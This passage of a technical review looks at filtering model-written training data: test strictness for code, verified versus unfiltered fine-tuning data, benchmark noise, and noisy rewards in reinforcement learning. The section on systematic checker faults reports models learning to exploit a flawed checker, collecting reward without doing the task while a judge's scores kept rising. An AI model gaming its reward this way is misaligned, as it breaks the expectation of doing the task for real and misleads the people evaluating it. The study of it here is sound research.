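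A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers set the pass threshold at only 60% and compared a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems against one with the proportions reversed. Training on the harder set gave a score 6 points higher, twice the gain from adding a second test. The difficulty ratings came from a model, so the categories are approximate.

They also compared three ways of writing tests, while still requiring solutions to pass all of them:

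- **Minimal:** the test writer gets only the problem description.
- **Structured:** it also gets a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and has to cover edge cases and logic that those tests missed.
- **Contrastive:** it gets several candidate solutions and has to write tests that at least one of them fails.

Structured tests raised the student's score by 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added another point. Better tests therefore helped about as much as adding a second test, without the drop that came with adding a third and fourth.

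Finally, they relaxed the pass threshold, accepting solutions that passed at least 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their tests. Thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results in most programming languages. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, the effect depended on the quality of the tests. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by 1 point with structured tests and by less with contrastive ones, but reduced it by half a point with minimal tests. LBPP has 633 tasks, so the 1-point gain is about six tasks and the half-point loss about three. The scores are averages over three training runs, but differences this small could still be noise.

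A simple calculation shows why the quality of the tests should matter. Suppose half of 10,000 solutions are wrong, each solution faces four tests, and each test wrongly fails 10% of correct solutions. A strong test passes 30% of wrong solutions and a weak one passes 70%. If the tests' mistakes are independent, the toy formula gives:

| Tests | Tests to pass | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Effective examples |
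|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 of 4 | 66% | 1% | 3,160 |
| Strong | 3 of 4 | 95% | 8% | 3,620 |
| Weak | 4 of 4 | 66% | 24% | 970 |
| Weak | 3 of 4 | 95% | 65% | 270 |

Relaxing the rule recovers the same number of correct solutions in both cases, but with weak tests it also lets in most of the wrong ones.

This can't fully explain the results, though. Gureja and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, and in the toy model a lower error rate is always better when size doesn't change. The gain from relaxing strong tests must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, most likely harder problems and more varied solutions.

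Human experts reviewed 300 Python examples and judged only 21% of the minimal tests to be both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of those solutions may still have been wrong, since the experts' tests could also have gaps, but the generated tests clearly rejected a lot of usable code.

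Correctness still matters. When the researchers trained on two different sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems, the solutions that passed most of their tests led to a score 3 points higher than those that failed nearly all of them.

For images, raising HalluciDoctor's threshold to 0.9 similarly lowered the student's test score. The method deletes phrases instead of whole examples, so the drop came from lost detail rather than fewer images.

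### What determines the best strictness?

**The raw error rate** determines how much a filter can help. VisionFoundry's verifier more than doubled the effective number of examples when 22% of the candidates were wrong. If only 2% were wrong and its false accept and false reject rates stayed the same, filtering would lower the effective number from about 9,220 to 8,880, because the verifier would discard 9% of the correct examples while removing very few errors. Filtering breaks even at a raw error rate of about 3%, and this threshold would be higher with a better teacher whose remaining mistakes are harder to detect. A developer who upgrades the teacher but keeps the old filter could therefore lose more from discarding correct examples than they gain from removing errors.

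The effect of changing the threshold depends on **the verifier's quality**. If the verifier is accurate, most examples that a slightly looser threshold adds are correct. With a poor verifier, most of them are errors, but a stricter threshold may select for easy questions or for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In the code experiments, improving the tests raised scores more than relaxing the threshold did, so developers with a weak verifier should probably improve it before tuning its threshold.

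**The cost of generating more** matters because a developer can often replace what the filter discards. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) derived a rule for buying data of varying quality on a limited budget: start with the type for which cost times the square of a corruption factor is lowest. In the toy model, this means comparing the cost per effective example. In the first table, one effective example takes about 3.2 candidates without a filter, 1.5 with one filter and 2.8 with two. The single filter is therefore cheapest unless checking a candidate costs more than about 1.2 times as much as generating it.

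The answer changes if training compute is the main constraint. A developer who has the compute to train on only 7,000 examples, but can generate candidates almost for free, might as well use both filters and double the number of candidates. The gain would be only about 4%, and less if the second filter removes the hard examples. If inputs are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, generating more answers to the same questions can't replace lost inputs, which favours a looser filter or one that rewrites examples.

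**The size of the student** is the least certain of these factors. In Sheen and Zhou's regression analysis, variance grows with the number of coefficients being updated, so a larger student with more trainable parameters needs more accepted data, which favours a looser threshold. But a large language model has usually learned a lot already, so it may need fewer examples of ordinary skills, and false ones may do it more harm. In the 2020 reading-comprehension experiments, the same filter could help the stronger student slightly and hurt the weaker one, which suggests that weaker students depend more on volume. The two students had similar numbers of parameters, however, so the difference may have more to do with how much they had already learned than with their size.

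## Does training on verified data beat training on everything?

Training on verified data does not reliably beat training on everything. Several research groups have fine-tuned one copy of a model on only the annotations that passed a filter and another on all of them, then compared the two on test questions. Filtering raised accuracy by about five points in some experiments, made no measurable difference in others, and lowered it by seven points in one of the largest.

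In most of the experiments, the unfiltered set is the filtered set plus the rejected examples, so it is larger, has a higher error rate, and usually contains more hard problems. Comparing sets of equal size controls for the amount of data but not for the difficulty of the problems.

### Where filtering helped

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models teach larger ones. Each teacher was a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, and it wrote one solution to each problem in a set of harder school maths problems. They trained separate copies of each student on all the solutions, on only those with a correct final answer, and on only those with a wrong one. The scores are averages across four maths benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

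| Student | Teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

(The paper's text gives 53.53% for the 14B student trained on correct traces, but its five benchmark scores average 53.18%.)

Training on only the correct traces gave the best result for all three student models. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the sets, but the correct traces are a subset of all the traces, so filtering helped even though it left less data. Training on only the wrong traces was also surprisingly useful, producing between 65% and 83% of the improvement that the correct ones did.

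The gain for the 32B student is doubtful because nearly all of it comes from AMC, a 40-question maths competition, where the score rose from 29 correct answers to 31. Without AMC, the gap between training on correct traces and training on all traces shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.1.

In *GeoThought*, Shi, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on geometry problems with diagrams. They started with 6,243 solutions that all matched a known answer, written by a strong teacher model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro. They then had the teacher write new questions about the same diagrams and answer each one eight times. The new questions had no reference answers, so the filter kept a question only if all eight answers agreed. Of 7,445 new examples, 4,591 passed.

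Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the original 6,243 solutions raised its score on GeoQA, a geometry test, from 38.33% to 58.43%. Adding all the new examples gave 58.46%, while adding only those with unanimous answers gave 63.43%. Including the other 2,854 examples, about a fifth of the largest training set, therefore cancelled a gain of about five points.

This result is uncertain. GeoQA has 754 questions, so a five-point gap is about 37 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 0 to 10 points. The filtered examples also helped three other students less, adding 1.7 to 3.2 points on GeoQA. On a second geometry test, they added only 0.6 to 1.7 points for all four students. Shi and colleagues tried the unfiltered additions on just one student.

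The training settings make the gain harder to explain. They cut each target text to 1,024 tokens, but the reasoning alone averages about 1,200 words. If both figures are right, many examples ended before the final answer, so the filter can't have helped much by removing wrong final answers. It may instead have helped by removing bad questions, since a question that doesn't fit its diagram is likely to get inconsistent answers.

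Verified data can also make a model worse. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the same four students on a public set of verified multiple-choice problems, and three of them lost between 5 and 13 points on GeoQA. The researchers had noticed that models often pick an option at random when solving multiple-choice questions, so a correct letter is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

*NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain, but a tiny one. A model wrote questions from web documents and, where possible, extracted a reference answer from the same document. Llama-3.3-70B then answered the questions, and a filter removed the 38% of answers that disagreed with the reference. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the remaining 7,646 examples scored 32.15% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 31.82% for a student trained on all 12,349. On MMLU-Pro,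 a broad exam, the scores were 50.06% and 49.92%.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the scores average three checkpoints from the end of training, so the first gap is two answers out of 594. The student scored 31.82% before any training, so training on the full set changed almost nothing, which makes this a poor test of whether the data was good. The result supports only the claim that discarding 38% of the examples did no harm, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that data quality outweighs quantity.

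### Where filtering made no difference or did harm

In an older experiment, described in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to turn questions into database queries, with Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher. They verified the teacher's answers by comparing them with known ones. In one version, they controlled for size by using the same number of examples in the verified and unverified sets. In the other, they generated up to 100,000 examples and trained only on those that passed.

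Neither version showed a significant benefit from verification. The teacher failed on only about 10% of the questions, so there were few errors to remove. By comparison, raising the number of unverified answers from 1,000 to 25,000, all to the same 1,000 questions, improved accuracy from 46% to 65%.

The largest loss comes from code. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, collected solutions to competition programming problems from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They had tests for 445,618 of the solutions, and about a third passed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the data and measured how often its programs solved new problems:

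| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The student trained on broken programs beat the one trained on working programs by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, or about 15 of its 279 problems. On CodeContests, the gap was only 0.2 points. The two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Faulty tests probably don't explain it either, because the paper describes the failing solutions as failing all tests, and a correct program is unlikely to do that when there are up to 50.

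In a much smaller experiment, Fan, Li and colleagues (*Hint Tuning*, 2026) found that training only on traces with correct answers lowered scores. To make reasoning models less wordy, they had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write traces for 1,000 hard problems, shortened many of the traces, and trained the model on the result. Training on all 1,000 gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME exam and 53.3% on HMMT, another maths competition. Training on just the 421 correct traces gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

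Each of these tests has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the model attempted each problem only once. The paper's main results average 16 attempts, and in them what seems to be the same method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score changed by more than 20 points between the two measurements, as much as the supposed benefit of the wrong traces. The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME, so training lowered that score with or without the filter.

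### Why OpenThoughts stopped filtering answers

The OpenThoughts project, which releases public datasets for training reasoning models, has tried both approaches. For its first large dataset, the developers checked DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, code and puzzle questions and kept about 114,000 examples. The unverified set had 173,000, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *OpenThinker 32B*. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that keeping the traces that failed verification can harm a 32-billion-parameter student, although the student trained on unverified data still did well against other models of its size. Verification therefore helped despite removing a third of the data.

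The third dataset gave a different result. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to design it, including a comparison of answer filters on training sets of equal size. They had R1 write 63,200 answers. For each filter, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the examples that passed. The table shows some of the results for maths data. The overall score averages eight benchmarks in maths, code and science.

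| Filter | Examples | Overall score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Training on verified data gave scores 1.6 points lower overall, and 3.4 points lower in maths, than training on a random selection. Each gap is about two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers hadn't also compared several other filters. Other filters scored highest for code data and science data, but none was clearly better than using every answer. The researchers therefore dropped answer filtering.

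Other choices mattered more. Selecting questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long answers from a model, raised scores by about 4 to 6 points over random selection. Switching the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B raised the overall score for maths data from 41.6 to 44.2, even though QwQ-32B scores lower than R1 on average.

Student size may not explain why verification seemed to help the 32B student and hurt the 7B one, because the two experiments also used different questions, different mixtures of subjects, and probably different verifiers. A fair test would train students of both sizes on the same two datasets.

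### The results side by side

| Study | Student and task | Verified examples | Unfiltered examples | Equal size? | Effect of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Xiao and colleagues | 7B, 14B and 32B, maths | Not reported | Not reported | No | +5.2, +3.2 and +1.1 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 3B, geometry with diagrams | 10,834 | 13,688 | No | +5.0 points |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | 8B, science | 7,646 | 12,349 | No | +0.3 and +0.1 points |
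| Chan and colleagues | 7B, database queries | Several sizes | Several sizes | Tested both ways | No significant gain |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 14B, code | 151,251 | 445,618 | No | −7.1 and −1.3 points |
| Fan and colleagues | 4B, maths | 421 | 1,000 | No | −6.7 and −20.0 points |
| Guha and colleagues | 7B, maths data | 31,600 | 31,600 | Yes | −1.6 points |
| Bespoke Labs | 32B, mixed subjects | 114,000 | 173,000 | No | Positive |

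Where a row has two effects for one student, they come from two benchmarks.

### How much of the split is noise?

Many of the benchmarks used to compare training on verified data with training on everything are too small to measure differences of a few points. Suppose two models are each right about half the time, and on 20% of questions exactly one of them is right. A researcher would need about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points at the usual 95% confidence level. GPQA Diamond has 198, and AIME has 30. Running each question several times reduces the noise from randomness in the models' answers, but it doesn't make up for a narrow selection of questions.

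Retesting can also change a score. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues report two sets of results for the 14B student trained on all traces. Its MATH score is 80.0% in the first and 78.8% in the second, and its AMC score is 57.5% and then 60.0%. The averages over five benchmarks are close (49.9% and 50.0%), so the average is more trustworthy than any single score.

Training also adds noise, since two students trained on the same data in a different order can end up with different scores. Most of these studies seem to have trained only one student per dataset. Repeated runs would show how large a gap between datasets has to be to exceed this noise.

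With these problems in mind, I would give the GPQA gain in *NaturalReasoning* and both losses in *Hint Tuning* almost no weight.

The seven-point loss in *OpenCodeReasoning* is harder to dismiss because Ahmad and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem. The five-point gain for the 7B student with a weak teacher is also harder to dismiss because it appeared on all five benchmarks.

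### How can a wrong answer teach?

A trace with a wrong final answer can consist mostly of correct steps. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues give an example from one of their weak teachers. In the problem, K is the number of sequences of up to ten subsets of {1, 2, …, 10} in which each subset contains the one before it, and the task is to find the last digit of K.

In a sequence of n subsets, each of the ten elements can first appear at any of the n positions or never appear at all. That gives n + 1 choices per element and (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences of length n, so

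K = 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰

The teacher found this formula and worked out the last digit of each term. But it wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0, when it ends in 5, so its final answer was 0 instead of 5. It also stated the subset condition backwards once, which didn't affect the count. An answer filter would discard this trace, although a student could learn the whole method from it.

Before training, the student gave every element three choices regardless of the sequence's length, and got 9. After training on the weak teacher's traces, it set up the problem the way the teacher had and did the arithmetic correctly.

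The teacher's solution to this problem is 1,038 tokens long. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token in an example equally, so the few wrong digits would make up about 1% or less of what a student learns to reproduce. If the annotation were just the final answer, the error would make up everything the student learns from that example. Filtering by final answer should therefore matter more for short answers than for long traces.

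The evidence for this is mixed. Filtering hurt with R1's long code traces, but it helped with the long geometry solutions and made no difference for database queries, which are fairly short. It brought only modest gains for VisionFoundry's short answers. A small part of a trace can also have a large effect, as the premature answers in Lee and colleagues' traces did.

Wrong traces can also teach a student how to lay out a long solution. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues compared two teachers, a 1.5B model trained to reason and a 32B model without that training. The smaller teacher was less accurate on AMC (27.5% against 42.5%), but its 7B student did better on MATH (71.2% against 67.2%). Wrong traces may help a student less if it can already reason at length, because it has less to learn from their layout. Most of the students in these studies were not yet reasoning models, so the results are of limited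 use to a developer who is training one now.

### Filters remove hard problems

Broken programs made better training data than working ones because, according to Ahmad and colleagues, the broken ones came from harder problems.

R1's test results suggest how large this effect can be. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 98.5% of easy problems, 79.8% of medium ones and 37.4% of hard ones. If R1 wrote equally many solutions at each level and succeeded at those rates, hard problems would make up a third of all the solutions, but 17% of the passing ones and 74% of the failing ones. Ahmad and colleagues had generated extra solutions to hard problems because R1 solved so few of them, and the filter undid part of that work.

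If difficulty is the explanation, training on correct solutions should work better when both sets cover the same problems. Gureja and colleagues found this when they compared better and worse solutions to the same programming problems. Ahmad and colleagues had many solutions to each problem and could have run a similar test, but they compared only the two sets as a whole.

The *OpenThoughts* results fit this explanation too. Selecting difficult questions was one of the most effective steps in that pipeline, and a correctness filter tends to keep easier ones. Fan and colleagues found that their correct traces varied much less in length than the full set, because the filter had removed many long attempts at hard problems. Their accuracy results are too noisy to show whether this did any harm.

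One possible remedy is to filter within each problem, keeping only correct traces if the teacher sometimes solves the problem and a failed trace if it never does. This would remove many errors without removing any problems. It resembles Amin and colleagues' use of outside answers for failed problems, which helped even when half of those answers were wrong. But a failed trace can come from a question that has no answer, and keeping that trace would do no good.

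### Does the amount of data explain it?

Training on verified data probably does not beat training on everything in most cases. Guha and colleagues doubled their unfiltered maths data from 31,600 to 63,200 examples and gained only 0.3 points. Their pipeline drew 16 answers per question, so the added examples were probably mostly further answers to the same questions. Fan and colleagues trained a 7B model on between 200 and 2,000 examples, and its AIME score stayed between 46.7% and 52.5%, with no clear trend.

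Dataset size may explain a small part of the loss in *OpenCodeReasoning*. The full set was almost three times as large as the failing set, but the student trained on it scored only 1.8 points higher. The student trained on the passing set scored 5.3 points lower than the one trained on the failing set, although the two sets were the same size. The kind of problem in the data therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

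Volume matters more when the added examples include new questions. Ahmad and colleagues got their largest improvements by adding varied and difficult problems, and accuracy was still rising at 736,712 examples. A filter that removes some answers to every question therefore does less harm than one that removes the same number of examples by dropping whole questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that this loss of questions may be one reason verification didn't help their student.

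### When the teacher is weak

Filtering should help more when the raw data contains more errors, and in one study it did. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues trained the same 7B student on traces from two teachers. The 1.5B teacher scored 59.0% on MATH, and keeping only its correct traces raised the student's average on the four maths benchmarks by 6.1 points. The 0.5B teacher scored 32.2%, and filtering its traces raised the average by 11.8 points.

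With the weaker teacher, training helped only when the traces were filtered for correctness. The student averaged 34.9% on the maths benchmarks before training, 32.5% after training on all the traces and 44.4% after training on only the correct ones.

Across the studies, the share of rejected examples doesn't predict how much filtering helps. Filtering rejected about 38% of the new examples in *GeoThought* and 38% of the examples in *NaturalReasoning*, but the gain was 5 points in the first and a fraction of a point in the second. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, filtering rejected 66% of the examples, and accuracy fell.

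The gap in ability between teacher and student may explain more. R1 is much stronger than the 14B student it taught, so even its failed attempts at hard problems can contain ideas the student wouldn't have produced. A 0.5B model's failed attempts are often worse than what a 7B student would produce on its own, and training on them makes the student worse. The equal-size test in *OpenThoughts*, where R1 taught a 7B student and verification didn't help, also fits this explanation.

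*GeoThought* is an exception, because filtering helped even though the teacher was far better than the student. However, the teacher also wrote the new questions, and some of them may have been impossible to answer from the diagram. A failed attempt usually means the problem is hard if a person wrote it, but it may mean the question is faulty if a model did, and a student learns little from faulty questions.

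The student's strength may also matter. With the same 1.5B teacher, filtering added 6.1 points for the 7B student but only 3.0 for the 14B student, which suggests that the stronger student was better at learning from flawed traces. But the 7B student was a specialized maths model and the 14B student wasn't, so size may not be the reason. Verification also helped a 32B student trained on the first OpenThoughts dataset, which is evidence against the idea that stronger students benefit less from filtering. A developer can test whether filtering helps a particular student by training it on a small sample of the data with and without the rejected examples, using the same problems in both sets.

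## How much harm do the surviving errors do during training?

Comparing filtered with unfiltered data can't isolate the harm from errors, because the rejected examples also tend to come from harder problems. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), for example, reports that wrong traces hurt on easy tasks but helped on hard ones. Researchers can better isolate the harm by adding a known share of errors to otherwise correct data. The resulting drop in performance is a rough estimate of the harm from a filter's residual error rate.

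### False text in supervised fine-tuning

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most of them, ChatGPT wrote two explanations, one for the correct answer and one for a randomly chosen wrong option. Cho then fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter models on versions of the data with different shares of false examples. The scores are averages over a broad set of benchmarks.

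| Share of false examples | LLaMA 1 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| 0% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| 75% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 45.7% |

Training on clean data raised average scores by only about a point, and making a quarter of the examples false more than cancelled that gain. Raising the share of false examples from 0 to 25% lowered LLaMA 2's average by 1.2 points, while raising it from 75% to 100% lowered it by 5.4. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, LLaMA 2 scored 57.5% after clean training and 19.7% after entirely false training. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably learned to avoid answers it recognized as correct. Retraining it on clean data recovered much but not all of the loss on most benchmarks.

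In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) found much less damage with far more data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths solutions by a model 50 times its size and made 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of them wrong. The wrong solutions were either the larger model's failed attempts or correct solutions attached to the wrong questions. With at least 256,000 examples, 20% wrong solutions reduced accuracy little or not at all. With mismatched questions, Llama-3.1-8B still did well when 40% of solutions were wrong.

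By the label-noise formula, a 20% error rate should cut the effective number of examples by 64%. That loss probably mattered little here because the 256,000 examples covered only about 6,500 different questions, or roughly 39 solutions per question, so most questions would still have had plenty of correct solutions. The number of questions mattered more. Increasing it from 1,000 to 6,500 while keeping the total at 256,000 examples raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

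Toshniwal and colleagues also tried to remove solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Four model-based filters discarded between 6% and 12% of 128,000 solutions. Student models trained on the rest scored between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without a filter. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged solutions and found that about 60% were flawed, so the filters probably removed errors amounting to 4% to 7% of the data. Removing them made no visible difference, which isn't surprising given how little harm the added errors did. Zhang's rule-based step checks, by contrast, did seem to help.

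Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained 361 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A program corrupted correct solutions by altering one equation, for instance by multiplying instead of dividing, and carrying the wrong number through to the end. The versions differed in the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong.

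The share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every example had an error. This is a much steeper drop than Cho found, perhaps because a small model with little maths training depends more on its examples. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last.

Correct traces with a wrong final answer did the most damage, and wrong traces with a correct final answer did the least. An answer filter removes the first type, unless its reference answer is wrong, but lets the second through. However, the test scored only final answers, so it would not have detected a decline in reasoning like the one in the earlier medical experiment.

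Misra and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using correct reference answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of the fine-tuning data, and the worst corrupted version finished only 1.8 points below the clean one. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, followed by the same reinforcement learning, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

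In this setting, fine-tuning seems to have mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and the later training fixed the rest. The later training may not work as well on harder problems, where a small model rarely finds a correct solution to learn from, and it also depends on correct rewards.

### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student makes several attempts at a question and a checker compares each one with a reference answer. A wrong reference or a faulty checker produces wrong rewards. The false accept rate a and the false reject rate b now describe the checker's verdicts on the student's attempts.

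*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the attempt is correct, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on the question or on what the attempt contains. For example, a checker that misjudges one attempt in ten by chance makes random errors, and one that rejects every answer written as a fraction makes systematic errors.

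The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. An accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A correct attempt therefore earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt with the student's other attempts at the same question. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the average reward is

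p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + pJ

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which on average leaves

- **for a correct attempt:** (1 − b) − (a + pJ) = (1 − p)J
- **for a wrong attempt:** a − (a + pJ) = −pJ

With a perfect checker, J is 1 and these values are 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the signal's size but not its direction. If the two error rates are equal, J is 1 − 2r, as in the label-noise formula.

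When J is positive, training still favours correct attempts, but more weakly. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, they favour wrong attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues that predicts slower learning in the first case, aimless drift in the second and collapse in the third. Experiments on code agreed with these predictions, but false accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same J. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

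The audited rates from earlier give a J of 0.88 for VisionFoundry's verifier and 0.44 for the Teacher-Answer gate. If their errors were random, training with either could in theory produce a good model, though it would take about twice as long with the gate.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Some models tolerate a great deal of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. J was only 0.2, so a fifth of the signal was enough to produce most of the gain. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was higher, at 0.4.

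The Qwen result may be too optimistic. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math's earlier training data probably included many of the problems, so almost any further training might have brought out what it had already learned. The concern is widespread because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. For models that process images, the survey reports only that they differ widely in how much label corruption they withstand.

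*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested random errors on programming problems, with unit tests as the clean checker. During training of Qwen3 8B, each problem had a set probability, the noise rate, of having every test result reversed for all of the model's attempts. At noise rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. From 40%, the losses were substantial. These estimates are uncertain, partly because the validation set has only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

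Scattered errors also lowered the final score more than errors grouped by problem. At 10% noise, reversing the results of all attempts at a problem together gave a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Reversing the results of individual attempts gave 0.863, and reversing individual test results gave 0.852. J was 0.8 in all three cases. Reversing all the results for a problem exactly reverses the ranking of its attempts, but the many problems with correct rankings outweigh the reversed ones. Scattered errors can scramble the ranking for every problem. The runs with scattered errors had only two repetitions each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

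Even random errors can do serious harm under other training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which they lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers trained the models for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also left out a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

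### When the errors follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues gave a checker specific faults and used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums with decimals. With a perfect checker, the models went from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, in line with the results above. Systematic false rejects also mostly delayed learning, even when the checker at first rejected almost every correct answer.

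Systematic false accepts were much worse. A model can learn to exploit a flawed checker and collect rewards without doing the task correctly. Accuracy stopped improving too early in some runs and collapsed in others. Gupta and Joshi report that one fault left accuracy at 64.3% and another at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. When one checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below, the trained models' accuracy levelled off. The researchers then made the checker stricter by accepting near misses on only one side. The stricter checker made fewer errors at first, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction.

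When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker every tenth step, runs that had levelled off mostly recovered. They needed it every second step to prevent a collapse.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so their main experiments contained no persistent fault, which they list as a limitation. They also tried replacing the unit tests with a model judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the second looks like the failures that Egashira and colleagues produced deliberately.

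The kind of error can't explain the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B under random flips, or the large differences between models in the study with fixed training time.

### Labels built from a model's own mistakes

The most relevant test for model-generated data is in Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose reference answers were the model's own wrong answers. They first removed the reference answers that turned out to be correct, which earlier experiments with the same data had left in.

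A model trained with every label wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The average drop in score across the benchmarks rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

J is a poor predictor of the harm from wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct attempt at that question, so b is 1 and J equals −a. When all labels were wrong, the model did slightly better than before training with one attempt per problem and worse with several, whereas the theory for random errors predicts a collapse. Zhu and Kang suggest that training reinforced mistakes the model already favoured. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct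 ones and explored fewer alternatives.

The formula does show that a wrong label is most harmful when a is high, meaning the student often makes the teacher's mistake, because training then strengthens that mistake. If the student never gives the same wrong answer as the label, all its attempts get no reward and it learns nothing from the question. Using a teacher and a student from the same model family is therefore risky, because they are more likely to share mistakes.

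Labels that rarely match the model's answers can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, possibly because GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. In a group of 16 attempts, a single accidental match counts almost four times as much as each match would if half the attempts matched.

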